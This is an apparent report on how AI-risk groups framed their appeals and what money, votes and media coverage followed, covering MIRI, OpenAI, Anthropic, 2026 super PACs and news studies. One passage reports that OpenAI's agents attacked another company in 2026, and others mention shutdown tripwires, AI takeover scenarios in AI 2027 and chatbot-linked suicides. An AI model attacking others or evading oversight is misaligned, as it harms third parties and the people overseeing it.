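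Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, grew out of GiveWell's search for unconventional causes. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funded more hopeful-sounding research in this field than any other donor, but it called its programme "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so it did not need a hopeful description of the subject to fund the work.

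Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led in its early years, became MIRI's largest supporter. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists grants of $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. By July 2022 the total exceeded $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's basic message had changed little since 2012, when Karnofsky advised people not to donate, but it now had a research record that outsiders could judge. In 2016 its researchers published *Logical Induction*, a paper on reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy cited a favourable outside review of this work among its reasons for the much larger 2017 grant.

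The largest gift of the period came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens valued at about $665 million. The sum is almost useless as evidence of how framing affects donations, because the tokens were a windfall. They belonged to another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, whose creators had sent Buterin a large share of the supply without his asking, and their price had soared in a speculative boom. He gave part of the windfall to an Indian COVID-19 relief fund. The gift to the institute also came two years before its open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it cannot have been a response to that warning. Buterin gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of Ethereum in the same year.

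### MIRI's turn to warning

By 2020 MIRI's leaders had lost confidence that their research would succeed in time. The reaction to ChatGPT, released in late 2022, convinced them that politicians and the public were more willing to hear about extinction risk than the leaders had thought. In 2023 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

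At the end of 2024, MIRI had just over two years of reserves and no urgent need for money, but it said it was fairly uncertain about funding for such a different strategy (MIRI, 2024). The reserves came from gifts in 2020 and 2021, so MIRI paid for the first few years of its warnings largely with money it had raised as a research institute.

The first proper test came in December 2025, a few months after the publication of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2025) described its new work as "raising an alarm" and repeated the book's prediction that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI aimed to raise $6 million, with $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which would match donors' gifts up to that amount.

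In the appeal, the institute also called the situation lethal by default "but not hopeless", and offered a draft international agreement and research on how governments could monitor the chips used to train AI. The appeal was therefore a remedy message too, with a halt replacing friendly AI as the remedy. It was still far closer to a warning than anything the institute had sent its donors before, and they now read about extinction first.

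MIRI's 2025 fundraiser missed its target. Donors gave $1.8 million, 41% of what MIRI had asked them for, and the match brought the total to $3.4 million. It was still the most successful fundraiser in the organisation's history, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Of about 350 donors, 195 had never given before. These new donors provided 38% of the money (about $685,000), which is more than the entire 2015 appeal for beneficial AI raised, before but not after adjusting for inflation. Donors gave 71% of the money on or after 25 December. Because so much can arrive late, the 2011 appeal being only 20% full as the year ended is weak evidence of how well it did.

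In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the rest of the fundraising target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts came to $16.3 million within a few months, more than Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in total by July 2022. MIRI, which had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, roughly tripled its reserves.

In October 2025 ten established foundations, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a coalition that pledged $500 million over five years. It promised to give ordinary people a say in how AI develops, and its priorities include democracy, education, work and the arts. Its message is mostly about present harms, with some hope of benefits, and extinction and friendly superintelligence play little part in it. The pledge suggests that large institutions will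 pay for AI causes that resemble what they already support. It also suggests that the rivalry between friendly AI and doom involves only some of the funders interested in AI, since most of these foundations had never regularly funded either.

### What else could explain the sums

| Year | Organisation and how it described its aim | Kind of message | Donor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute: build a friendly, self-improving AI | Benefit, with some remedy | Brian and Sabine Atkins | Founding money |
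| 2005–06 | Singularity Institute: same aim | Benefit, with some remedy | Peter Thiel and people whose gifts he matched | Match of up to $100,000 |
| 2010–11 | Singularity Institute: encourage a good outcome from machine intelligence | Remedy | Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and people whose gifts they matched | Match of up to $125,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute: research to keep AI beneficial | Remedy | Elon Musk | $10 million |
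| 2015 | MIRI: remove technical obstacles to beneficial AI | Remedy | 263 donors | $631,957 |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI: make AI provably beneficial | Remedy | Open Philanthropy | About $5.6 million |
| 2016–22 | MIRI: tools to make AI safer and more reliable | Remedy | Open Philanthropy | Over $14.7 million |
| 2021 | Future of Life Institute: reduce large-scale risks from technology | Remedy | Vitalik Buterin | Tokens valued at about $665 million |
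| 2025 | Humanity AI: give people a say in how AI develops | Present harm, with some benefit | Ten foundations | $500 million pledged over five years |
| 2025 | MIRI: raise the alarm and halt superintelligence | Warning, with some remedy | About 350 donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million |
| 2026 | MIRI: same aim | Warning, with some remedy | Dustin Moskovitz and an anonymous donor | $12.9 million |

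Nearly all the organisations in this field used remedy messages between 2015 and 2021, so nearly all the money went to organisations that used them. The number of remedy messages in the table and the size of the gifts in those years are therefore weak evidence for the claim. None of these organisations was fundraising mainly with a warning in 2015, so the table cannot show how much one would have raised.

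The same few donors also appear repeatedly. Tallinn matched donations in 2010 and is the main donor to the fund that matched them in 2025. Moskovitz's fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI when it was a research institute, and later for the $10 million it received as a campaigning organisation. Moskovitz, the anonymous donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together provided 89% of the $16.3 million. When an organisation depends this heavily on three donors, its income can triple because one of them becomes richer or is persuaded to give more.

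These donors based their decisions on more than a slogan. Before he gave, Tallinn spent several days looking around the Bay Area for someone who could refute the institute's ideas, and found nobody. In an interview that GiveWell (2011) published, he said he wanted practical tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to misbehave, but he admitted that their current value was hard to assess. A person who investigates a charity this closely will learn about both the danger and the plan, whichever comes first in the appeal. The wording probably matters more to a small donor who spends two minutes on the website.

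Credentials are another rival explanation. Russell's centre and the Singularity Institute of 2011 both wanted AI that would reliably do what is good for people, and much of their wording was interchangeable. But the centre had a famous professor and a major university behind it, while the institute had few academic publications and had recently lost a fifth of a year's budget to theft. Muehlhauser recognised this advantage when he compared his institute with Bostrom's at Oxford, where the university's name lent credibility to the whole subject.

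Both organisations could also offer funders research that experts could assess. This explanation is the most favourable to the claim, because a message about friendly AI leads naturally to a research programme and a bare prediction of doom does not. It fits the finding that frightening messages have more influence when they include evidence that the recommended action works. But a research programme also gives its funder papers to read and people to hire, and MIRI's history suggests that these mattered more than the description. MIRI already had the plan in 2012, when Karnofsky turned it down. Since 2023 MIRI has shown that a campaign can also have definite products, such as a bestselling book and a draft treaty.

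Finally, AI improved enormously. In 2011 the institute was asking for help with a machine that most scientists thought was many decades away, if it was possible at all. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, and their makers said openly that they were aiming for superintelligence. Any message about AI would probably have raised more in 2025 than in 2011. The technology boom and the rise of cryptocurrencies also enriched the sort of person who gives to these causes. MIRI suspected that weak cryptocurrency prices had held back its 2025 appeal.

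Case histories like these cannot prove that one message raises more money than another. MIRI might have raised more in December 2025 with an appeal for beneficial AI. Groups that failed to find donors with either message have also mostly left no accounts to compare. But a single case can refute a general rule. MIRI's record fundraiser, like the $12.9 million that came after it, refutes the rule that donors will not pay for warnings of extinction, even if some of the money was given because of the draft treaty.

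A randomised test of two appeals would be better evidence, but for an organisation of MIRI's size it might still be inconclusive. With about 350 gifts in all, a split of 190 to 160 between the two versions could easily be due to chance, and a single large donation could change which version raised more money.

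## Investors, political campaigns and governments

MIRI's best fundraiser and the large gifts that followed it brought in $16.3 million. Anthropic, whose leaders also call advanced AI a grave danger, raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. Most of the gap exists because Anthropic's investors got shares in a business with billions of dollars in sales, not because of how the two organizations describe AI risk.

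### Companies that promise safe AI

OpenAI allows a better comparison than most companies because it has sought both donations and investment while describing its purpose in much the same way. When it started as a non-profit, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Its announcement mainly stressed benefits, with half a sentence on the enormous damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". Musk, Thiel and other backers, including Amazon Web Services and Infosys, committed $1 billion.

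Most of that money never arrived. OpenAI later said that donors had given it about $130 million in all. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and that summer Microsoft invested $1 billion, several times what all the donors had given. OpenAI's stated mission had hardly changed, though by then it also had more than three years of research to show. The comparison still suggests that a promise of beneficial AI raises far more money when funders can own part of the result.

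OpenAI's founding statement originally expressed the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both give this wording. The version now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible". The missing "safely" seems to have mattered little, and there is no sign that it cost the company any money.

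Safety probably mattered more to Anthropic's first investors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), former OpenAI employees founded the company because they thought OpenAI was paying less attention to its original mission of developing AI safely. Anthropic announced its first round, of $124 million, in May 2021, saying it would build "more reliable, general AI systems". Tallinn led the round and Moskovitz took part, and both have also funded MIRI's work. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was then a major donor to work on existential risk, led the next round, of $580 million. Anthropic had almost nothing to sell at the time, so a promise of safer AI may well have decided who invested. By September 2025, when ordinary investment firms led a $13 billion round, Anthropic was reporting sales at a rate of more than $5 billion a year, which gave investors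 a reason to want a share even if they didn't care about safety.

Safe Superintelligence is the company most similar to the early Singularity Institute. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, founded it with two partners in June 2024, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It raised $1 billion within three months and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025, although it had nothing on sale. Investors will therefore fund a plan to build friendly AI before there is any product, if someone with Sutskever's record leads it and they stand to profit. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the first investors, later became the largest funder of a campaign against strict AI regulation, and is therefore unlikely to have invested out of fear of extinction.

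### The argument that doom is marketing

Some critics think AI companies talk about doom because it attracts money, which is almost the reverse of the claim about friendly AI. This idea grew out of a broader complaint about writing on technology. Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, attacked what he called "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and turns them into fears. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offers investors. If Meta's advertising really could make people buy anything, its shares would be a bargain, so a critic who warns of this power is repeating the sales pitch. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case about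 AI, treating those who predict doom and those who predict paradise as essentially alike.

Applied to extinction warnings, the argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone implies that AI will be immensely powerful.
2. Investors want to own powerful technology.
3. A company that warns of doom will therefore raise more money.

The first step is sound but limited. The warning implies only that somebody, not necessarily the company giving the warning, will build such a machine, and that its owner may be unable to control it.

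Safe Superintelligence is good evidence for the second step, since investors paid billions for a share of a power that did not yet exist. But they want to profit from that power, and an AI that kills its owners, or that governments ban, earns nothing. Investors also have other ways of judging how powerful a technology is. Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion because of demand for its chips (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly complained about talk of AI doom.

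The third step is the weakest because it leaves out how warnings can hurt a company by prompting new laws, frightening customers and giving opponents something to quote. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won re-election in Georgia in November 2026, used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own AI risks human extinction. Establishing that warnings benefit companies overall would require comparing similar companies that warned more and less, or one company before and after it changed its tone, which nobody seems to have done.

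Defenders of the warnings reply that they first came from people with nothing to sell. Bostrom wrote about superintelligence and extinction in 2002, when he was an academic philosopher and no company was offering a chatbot. MIRI has since called for a halt that would put every chatbot company out of that business. This shows that the warnings were not invented as advertising, but companies may still repeat them for their own benefit, even if they are true.

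The companies' own conduct is better evidence about their motives. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, after its agents attacked another company. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of the results of internal safety tests. Giving up a release costs far more than issuing a press statement. A sceptic could answer that a company facing lawsuits and official inquiries has commercial reasons to be careful, and that calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. Both points may be partly right, but the second is less convincing because the company also lost the sales.

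Vinsel also makes a complaint that these replies do not address. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a 2024 essay in which he argues that researchers who publicly deplore technology's harms tend to study the latest heavily promoted inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect the things that are hurting people now. Even a sincere warning from which nobody profits could draw attention away from present harms in this way.

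### Two rival networks in the 2026 elections

Investors also paid for much of the political argument over AI before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, largely through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks dominated election spending on AI. The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

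| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
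| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Other tallies are lower. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that put all spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals probably include money the tracker does not count, such as grants to other groups and spending on state races.

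On these figures, the side that wanted more safeguards spent more than the side that wanted fewer, but this does not show that warnings now raise more political money than promises do. According to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*, Leading the Future had taken in about $125.8 million by late October, $125 million of it from one firm and four individuals. It did not spend everything it had. Public First also depended on the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm early in the year, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the use of its donations on elections. A company that had prospered by promising safe AI was helping to pay for the case for safety laws, which is very different from a charity raising money with a warning.

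### What the advertisements talked about

Neither network campaigned much on friendly AI or on doom, and the Los Angeles Times found that both had largely avoided mentioning AI. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Oregon for standing up to drug companies, and another quoted President Trump's praise for a Republican in Utah. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a committee in Leading the Future's network spent about $372,000 in Texas promoting Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The advertisement's closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won his primary, which suggests that praising a candidate's loyalty to Trump works in a Republican primary.

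Public First was more willing to mention AI, but it focused on familiar worries. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), the group's first advertisement in Tennessee supported a child-safety bill and an AI bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn. An allied committee backed a Nebraska senator who wanted to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries.

The major exception was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Public First used a short remedy message in its advertisement, telling voters that Bores, as a computer engineer, had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI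 could be" and had written a law to deal with it.

Bores's opponents responded with advertisements about his past associations rather than the benefits of AI. In one, they mentioned the support he had once received from Bankman-Fried, by then a convicted fraudster, and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" In another, they attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said, according to CNN's Wright, who pointed out that one of Palantir's founders was among the network's backers. The network wanted fewer AI rules, but it had apparently decided that Manhattan voters would respond better to distrust of technology companies than to enthusiasm for their products.

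Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a defeat for the remedy message. Voters had also heard a great deal about immigration enforcement and fraud.

By the autumn, most political advertising about AI concerned the data centres that run it. AdImpact, which tracks advertising, counted $173 million of spending on general election advertisements about data centres, of which Democrats paid for $140 million. Almost all the advertisements were negative. The total was more than both AI networks spent in the entire cycle. AdImpact could not name a single commercial openly in favour of data centres when Otterbein and Thompson asked for examples (*Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, 2026).

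At least a few advertisements promoted the benefits of AI. Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, ordered at least $2.5 million of television time in Ohio from early September, and smaller amounts in Wisconsin and Kansas. Its advertisements invited viewers to think of data centres as "electricians, engineers, manufacturers" and credited them with more than 95,000 jobs in the state. The group registered them as issue advertisements that endorsed no candidate, which may be why AdImpact missed them. They are the campaign's clearest messages about benefits, but they focused on construction work and local investment and did not mention curing diseases.

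The tone online changed just as markedly. Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) used an AI model to classify 20,751 political advertisements that mentioned data centres. Between January and October, the share supporting data centres fell from 42% to 3%, while the share criticising them rose from 31% to 57%. In a check against 300 advertisements classified by hand, the model was right 95% of the time, so its errors cannot explain a swing this large.

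The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, examined Democrats' messages in *The AI Election* (2026). It counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements on holding the industry to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The most common theme tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, and others spoke of protecting children or of AI being used to refuse health care.

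Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test their messages before spending heavily on them, so more than 130 campaigns must have separately found that this message worked. The argument has some merit, because a campaign that chooses a bad message can lose the election as well as its money. But campaigns share consultants and copy each other, so these were not 130 independent tests. A message can also appeal to a party's supporters without winning over anyone else.

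### Which results can be tied to a message

Of the candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 out of 48 won, compared with 10 out of 17 for Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, and a high success rate achieved this way measures how well a committee predicts winners. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains the practice using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

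South Carolina offers the best case that the message had an effect. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who had held her late brother's seat only since July. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". According to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*, one advertisement against her said that data centres were paying for her campaign. The industry's spending thus became part of a present-harm message. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

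However, she lost on a night when Democrats also won in Texas and many Republicans who had never mentioned data centres were defeated. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes several Democrats who used voters' unease about the industry and won, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Democrats had spent nearly $28 million there on advertisements about data centres, about eleven times the known cost of Build American AI's television campaign in the state, so Ohio is a poor test of whether the benefit message would have worked with equal spending. Cryptocurrency committees also spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out, so money alone did not decide the race either.

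Local referendums are easier to interpret than elections, because people vote on a proposal rather than a candidate or party. According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This is strong evidence that people in those places didn't want a data centre, but it says little about whether they worry that AI could cause human extinction, since someone can oppose a data centre because of its water use or its effect on electricity bills.

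The New York primary had a more traceable effect on the campaign's funders. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after strong protests from OpenAI's staff. Ron Conway, the committee's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The networks then largely avoided close contests. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

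Even the candidates whom the industry helped to elect did not always agree with it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids".

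### New names for government institutes

The British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. Each had announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their dangers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, set up a team there on criminal misuse of AI, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as an end to regulation that had held innovators back.

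Neither Britain nor the United States announced a new budget when it renamed its AI safety institute. The original name had not determined funding either, since Britain started with £100 million, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in its first year.

After it was renamed, the American centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also took on the job of resisting foreign rules that might burden American companies. In Britain, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. In July 2025, a few months after the government removed "safety" from its name, the British institute launched a £15 million fund with outside partners for research on alignment, a goal close to friendly AI. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model,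 before or after the name changes.

These decisions show which words ministers expected to be useful. In 2025, "security" and "innovation" appealed to them more than "safety" did. The decisions are weak evidence of what the public would support, because neither government is known to have first compared how voters responded to the names.

By the autumn of 2026, extinction was no longer an awkward subject in Washington, but the new language had brought few obligations. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. New York's RAISE Act, whose full title still contains the word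 "safety", imposes narrower but legally binding duties on the same companies.

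## How the media cover AI's promise and danger

Most people hear about AI from journalists, films and television long before they see a charity's appeal or a campaign advertisement, and what they have already heard affects how they interpret those messages. Another warning of extinction would add little if newspapers printed one every day, while a proposal for a benevolent AI might sound like another product launch to readers used to seeing companies' promises repeated.

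### How researchers measure coverage

Researchers usually study media coverage of AI through content analysis. They collect a sample of articles, write a coding scheme (a list of categories with definitions) and sort each article or passage into the categories. Sorting takes judgement, so two or more people, called coders, sort some of the same material separately and compare their answers. A common measure of their agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

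Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used this method in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, starting with links to 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that mentioned AI. They kept only national news outlets with a known political leaning and downloaded 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Paywalls blocked many of the others, so paywalled newspapers are probably under-represented. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out 16,312 articles that described a negative impact of AI and summarised each impact in a sentence. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, with close agreement (alpha = 0.97), and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

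The model was much less reliable than the human coders. The researchers therefore reported only six broad categories, in which it had found at least 70% of the cases that the coders found. In some categories, only about 60 to 65% of the cases it flagged were correct. Missed cases and false positives partly cancel out in the total count. If a model finds 70% of the true cases and 65% of the cases it flags are correct, the true number is about 93% of the number it flags.

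Even a perfect count of articles would not show how readers interpreted them. One front-page story may reach more people than a hundred short items, and editors may print warnings because their readers are already worried. Surveying the same people more than once can help a little. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans who followed technology news were more likely to mention both AI's contribution to progress and its possible catastrophes. Following such news also predicted how their support for AI changed over the next several months. But people choose what they read, so an existing interest in technology could explain part of the link.

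### From optimism to caution

In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published a study of 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz also found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hopes for its use in healthcare. Both can grow when a newspaper writes more about a subject, so coverage can be optimistic on average even as the number of warnings rises.

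British coverage of AI relied heavily on companies. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen led a study of this coverage at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Readers therefore saw many messages about AI's benefits, often from people with products to sell.

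Brewer and colleagues found a similar lean in coverage from March to October 2020, with the "social progress" frame appearing in 55% and the "Pandora's box" frame in 33%. Those were the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and stories about using computers to fight the virus may have made AI look unusually good.

The tone of coverage changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), researchers compared articles from before and after the release and found that the later ones were more cautious, even alarmist. The later articles also mentioned government agencies and people in leadership positions more often. The researchers note that their counts cannot show what caused the change. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil,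 from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found that journalists were fascinated by ChatGPT but more critical than common complaints about media hype suggest.

More recent American coverage has remained cautious. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three leading US dailies, found a more positive tone only when no one except developers or vendors discussed their tools. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which draws on 12,924 articles from 12 sources, refers in its subtitle to the "cautionary bias" of North American news. Danish coverage was more positive. According to the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), 47% of 498 articles were positive and 32% neutral. But those articles were all about AI in companies, where one would expect to read about higher productivity rather than existential risk.

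### How much of the coverage is about extinction

Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found AI in about 10% of stories from January 2025 to June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles on AI's risks grew from 0.31% of everything The Wall Street Journal published in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, rising especially sharply after 2022. That count covers AI risks in general, not just extinction.

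Extinction is a small part of this coverage. In the 27-country sample, Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 7.24% of the articles on AI's negative impacts. That is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all the AI articles they downloaded. The category also included losing control of AI in a way that leads to war, so the share that mentioned human extinction must have been smaller. Half of the articles on negative impacts covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Coverage of AI's dangers between 2022 and 2024 was therefore mostly about present harms.

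*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a much smaller Swedish study, found a similar pattern. It sorted 74 articles published after ChatGPT's release by their main subject. Sixteen were about ethics, 10 about regulation and nine about risk, including one that called AI a major existential risk for humanity.

Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), their companion study of six countries, found that when American outlets wrote about AI safety, right-leaning ones tended to discuss machines that might annihilate humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Still, right-leaning outlets covered deliberate misuse far more than existential risks, mentioning it in 43.1% of their articles.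 One of their worries was that the government would use AI to promote left-wing views. Conservative readers may therefore have seen the extinction warning alongside complaints about "woke" chatbots, which could make them more likely to distrust AI companies or to see the whole subject as party politics.

Nobody seems to have published a count of extinction stories for 2025 or 2026, but the indirect evidence does not suggest a surge before the summer of 2026. Simon's figure for all AI coverage stayed at around 10% throughout. The US dailies in *Disappointment or hype?* emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. Carma, which sells media analysis, studied 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 for *Perceptions of AI* (2026). The topics it examined more closely include military uses of AI, a backlash among young people and the influence of chief executives. According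 to the report's headline, the media have shifted from presenting AI as a productivity tool to presenting it as "strategic infrastructure".

### The public warnings of 2023 and 2025

Media attention is low on average but rises in short bursts. The first came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it.

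The letter was a remedy message because it asked for a specific halt. The CAIS statement was much closer to a plain warning, since it named the danger without saying what anyone should do. Trippenbach and colleagues advise against talking about extinction, but they consider the statement the most successful effort so far at getting the attention of the public and the media. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed it in a speech to the European Parliament. The warning was heard even though it offered no remedy, but the signatories' fame must have helped, and a sentence is easier to sign and quote than a letter.

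Journalists also made the statement sound more urgent than it was. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a paper on how people talk about AI, suggests that some signatories only meant to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period. The headlines implied that credible experts thought extinction might be near.

Two longer works followed in 2025. *AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed story about the next few years, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The other is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *AI 2027* won media attention but doubt that the attention will lead the public to act.

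Academic critics were unimpressed by the certainty of these works. Morris calls the book an extreme case that puts the probability of doom at nearly 100% and relies on thought experiments. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) groups the two works as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

That summary leaves out the ways of escape in both works. The book's prediction depends on somebody building a superintelligence, and it calls on governments to prevent that. *AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which people slow AI development and humanity survives. The public may therefore have heard both works only as warnings. This is a problem for anyone using a remedy message, because the frightening half makes a better headline and the remedy may never reach the reader.

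Morris also fears that such warnings will lead people to reject safe and useful applications of AI, such as those in medicine, and to overlook more pressing problems. She writes that in extreme cases they might inspire violence, and cites a person who attacked Altman's home and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters in early 2026. These concerns are reasons to phrase warnings carefully, but they do not show that the warnings are false. Morris argues that point separately, calling the feared events extremely unlikely.

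### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends, which charts how often people search for a term, to see whether the warnings had any lasting effect on the public. Their data cover worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025.

Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the CAIS statement appeared, but stayed very low overall. The British government's summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November made little difference. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher, peaking after news reports about three people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots: a Belgian man (reported in April 2023), 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III (October 2024) and 16-year-old Adam Raine (August 2025). A small rise in searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025 was a side effect of the much larger interest in Raine's death.

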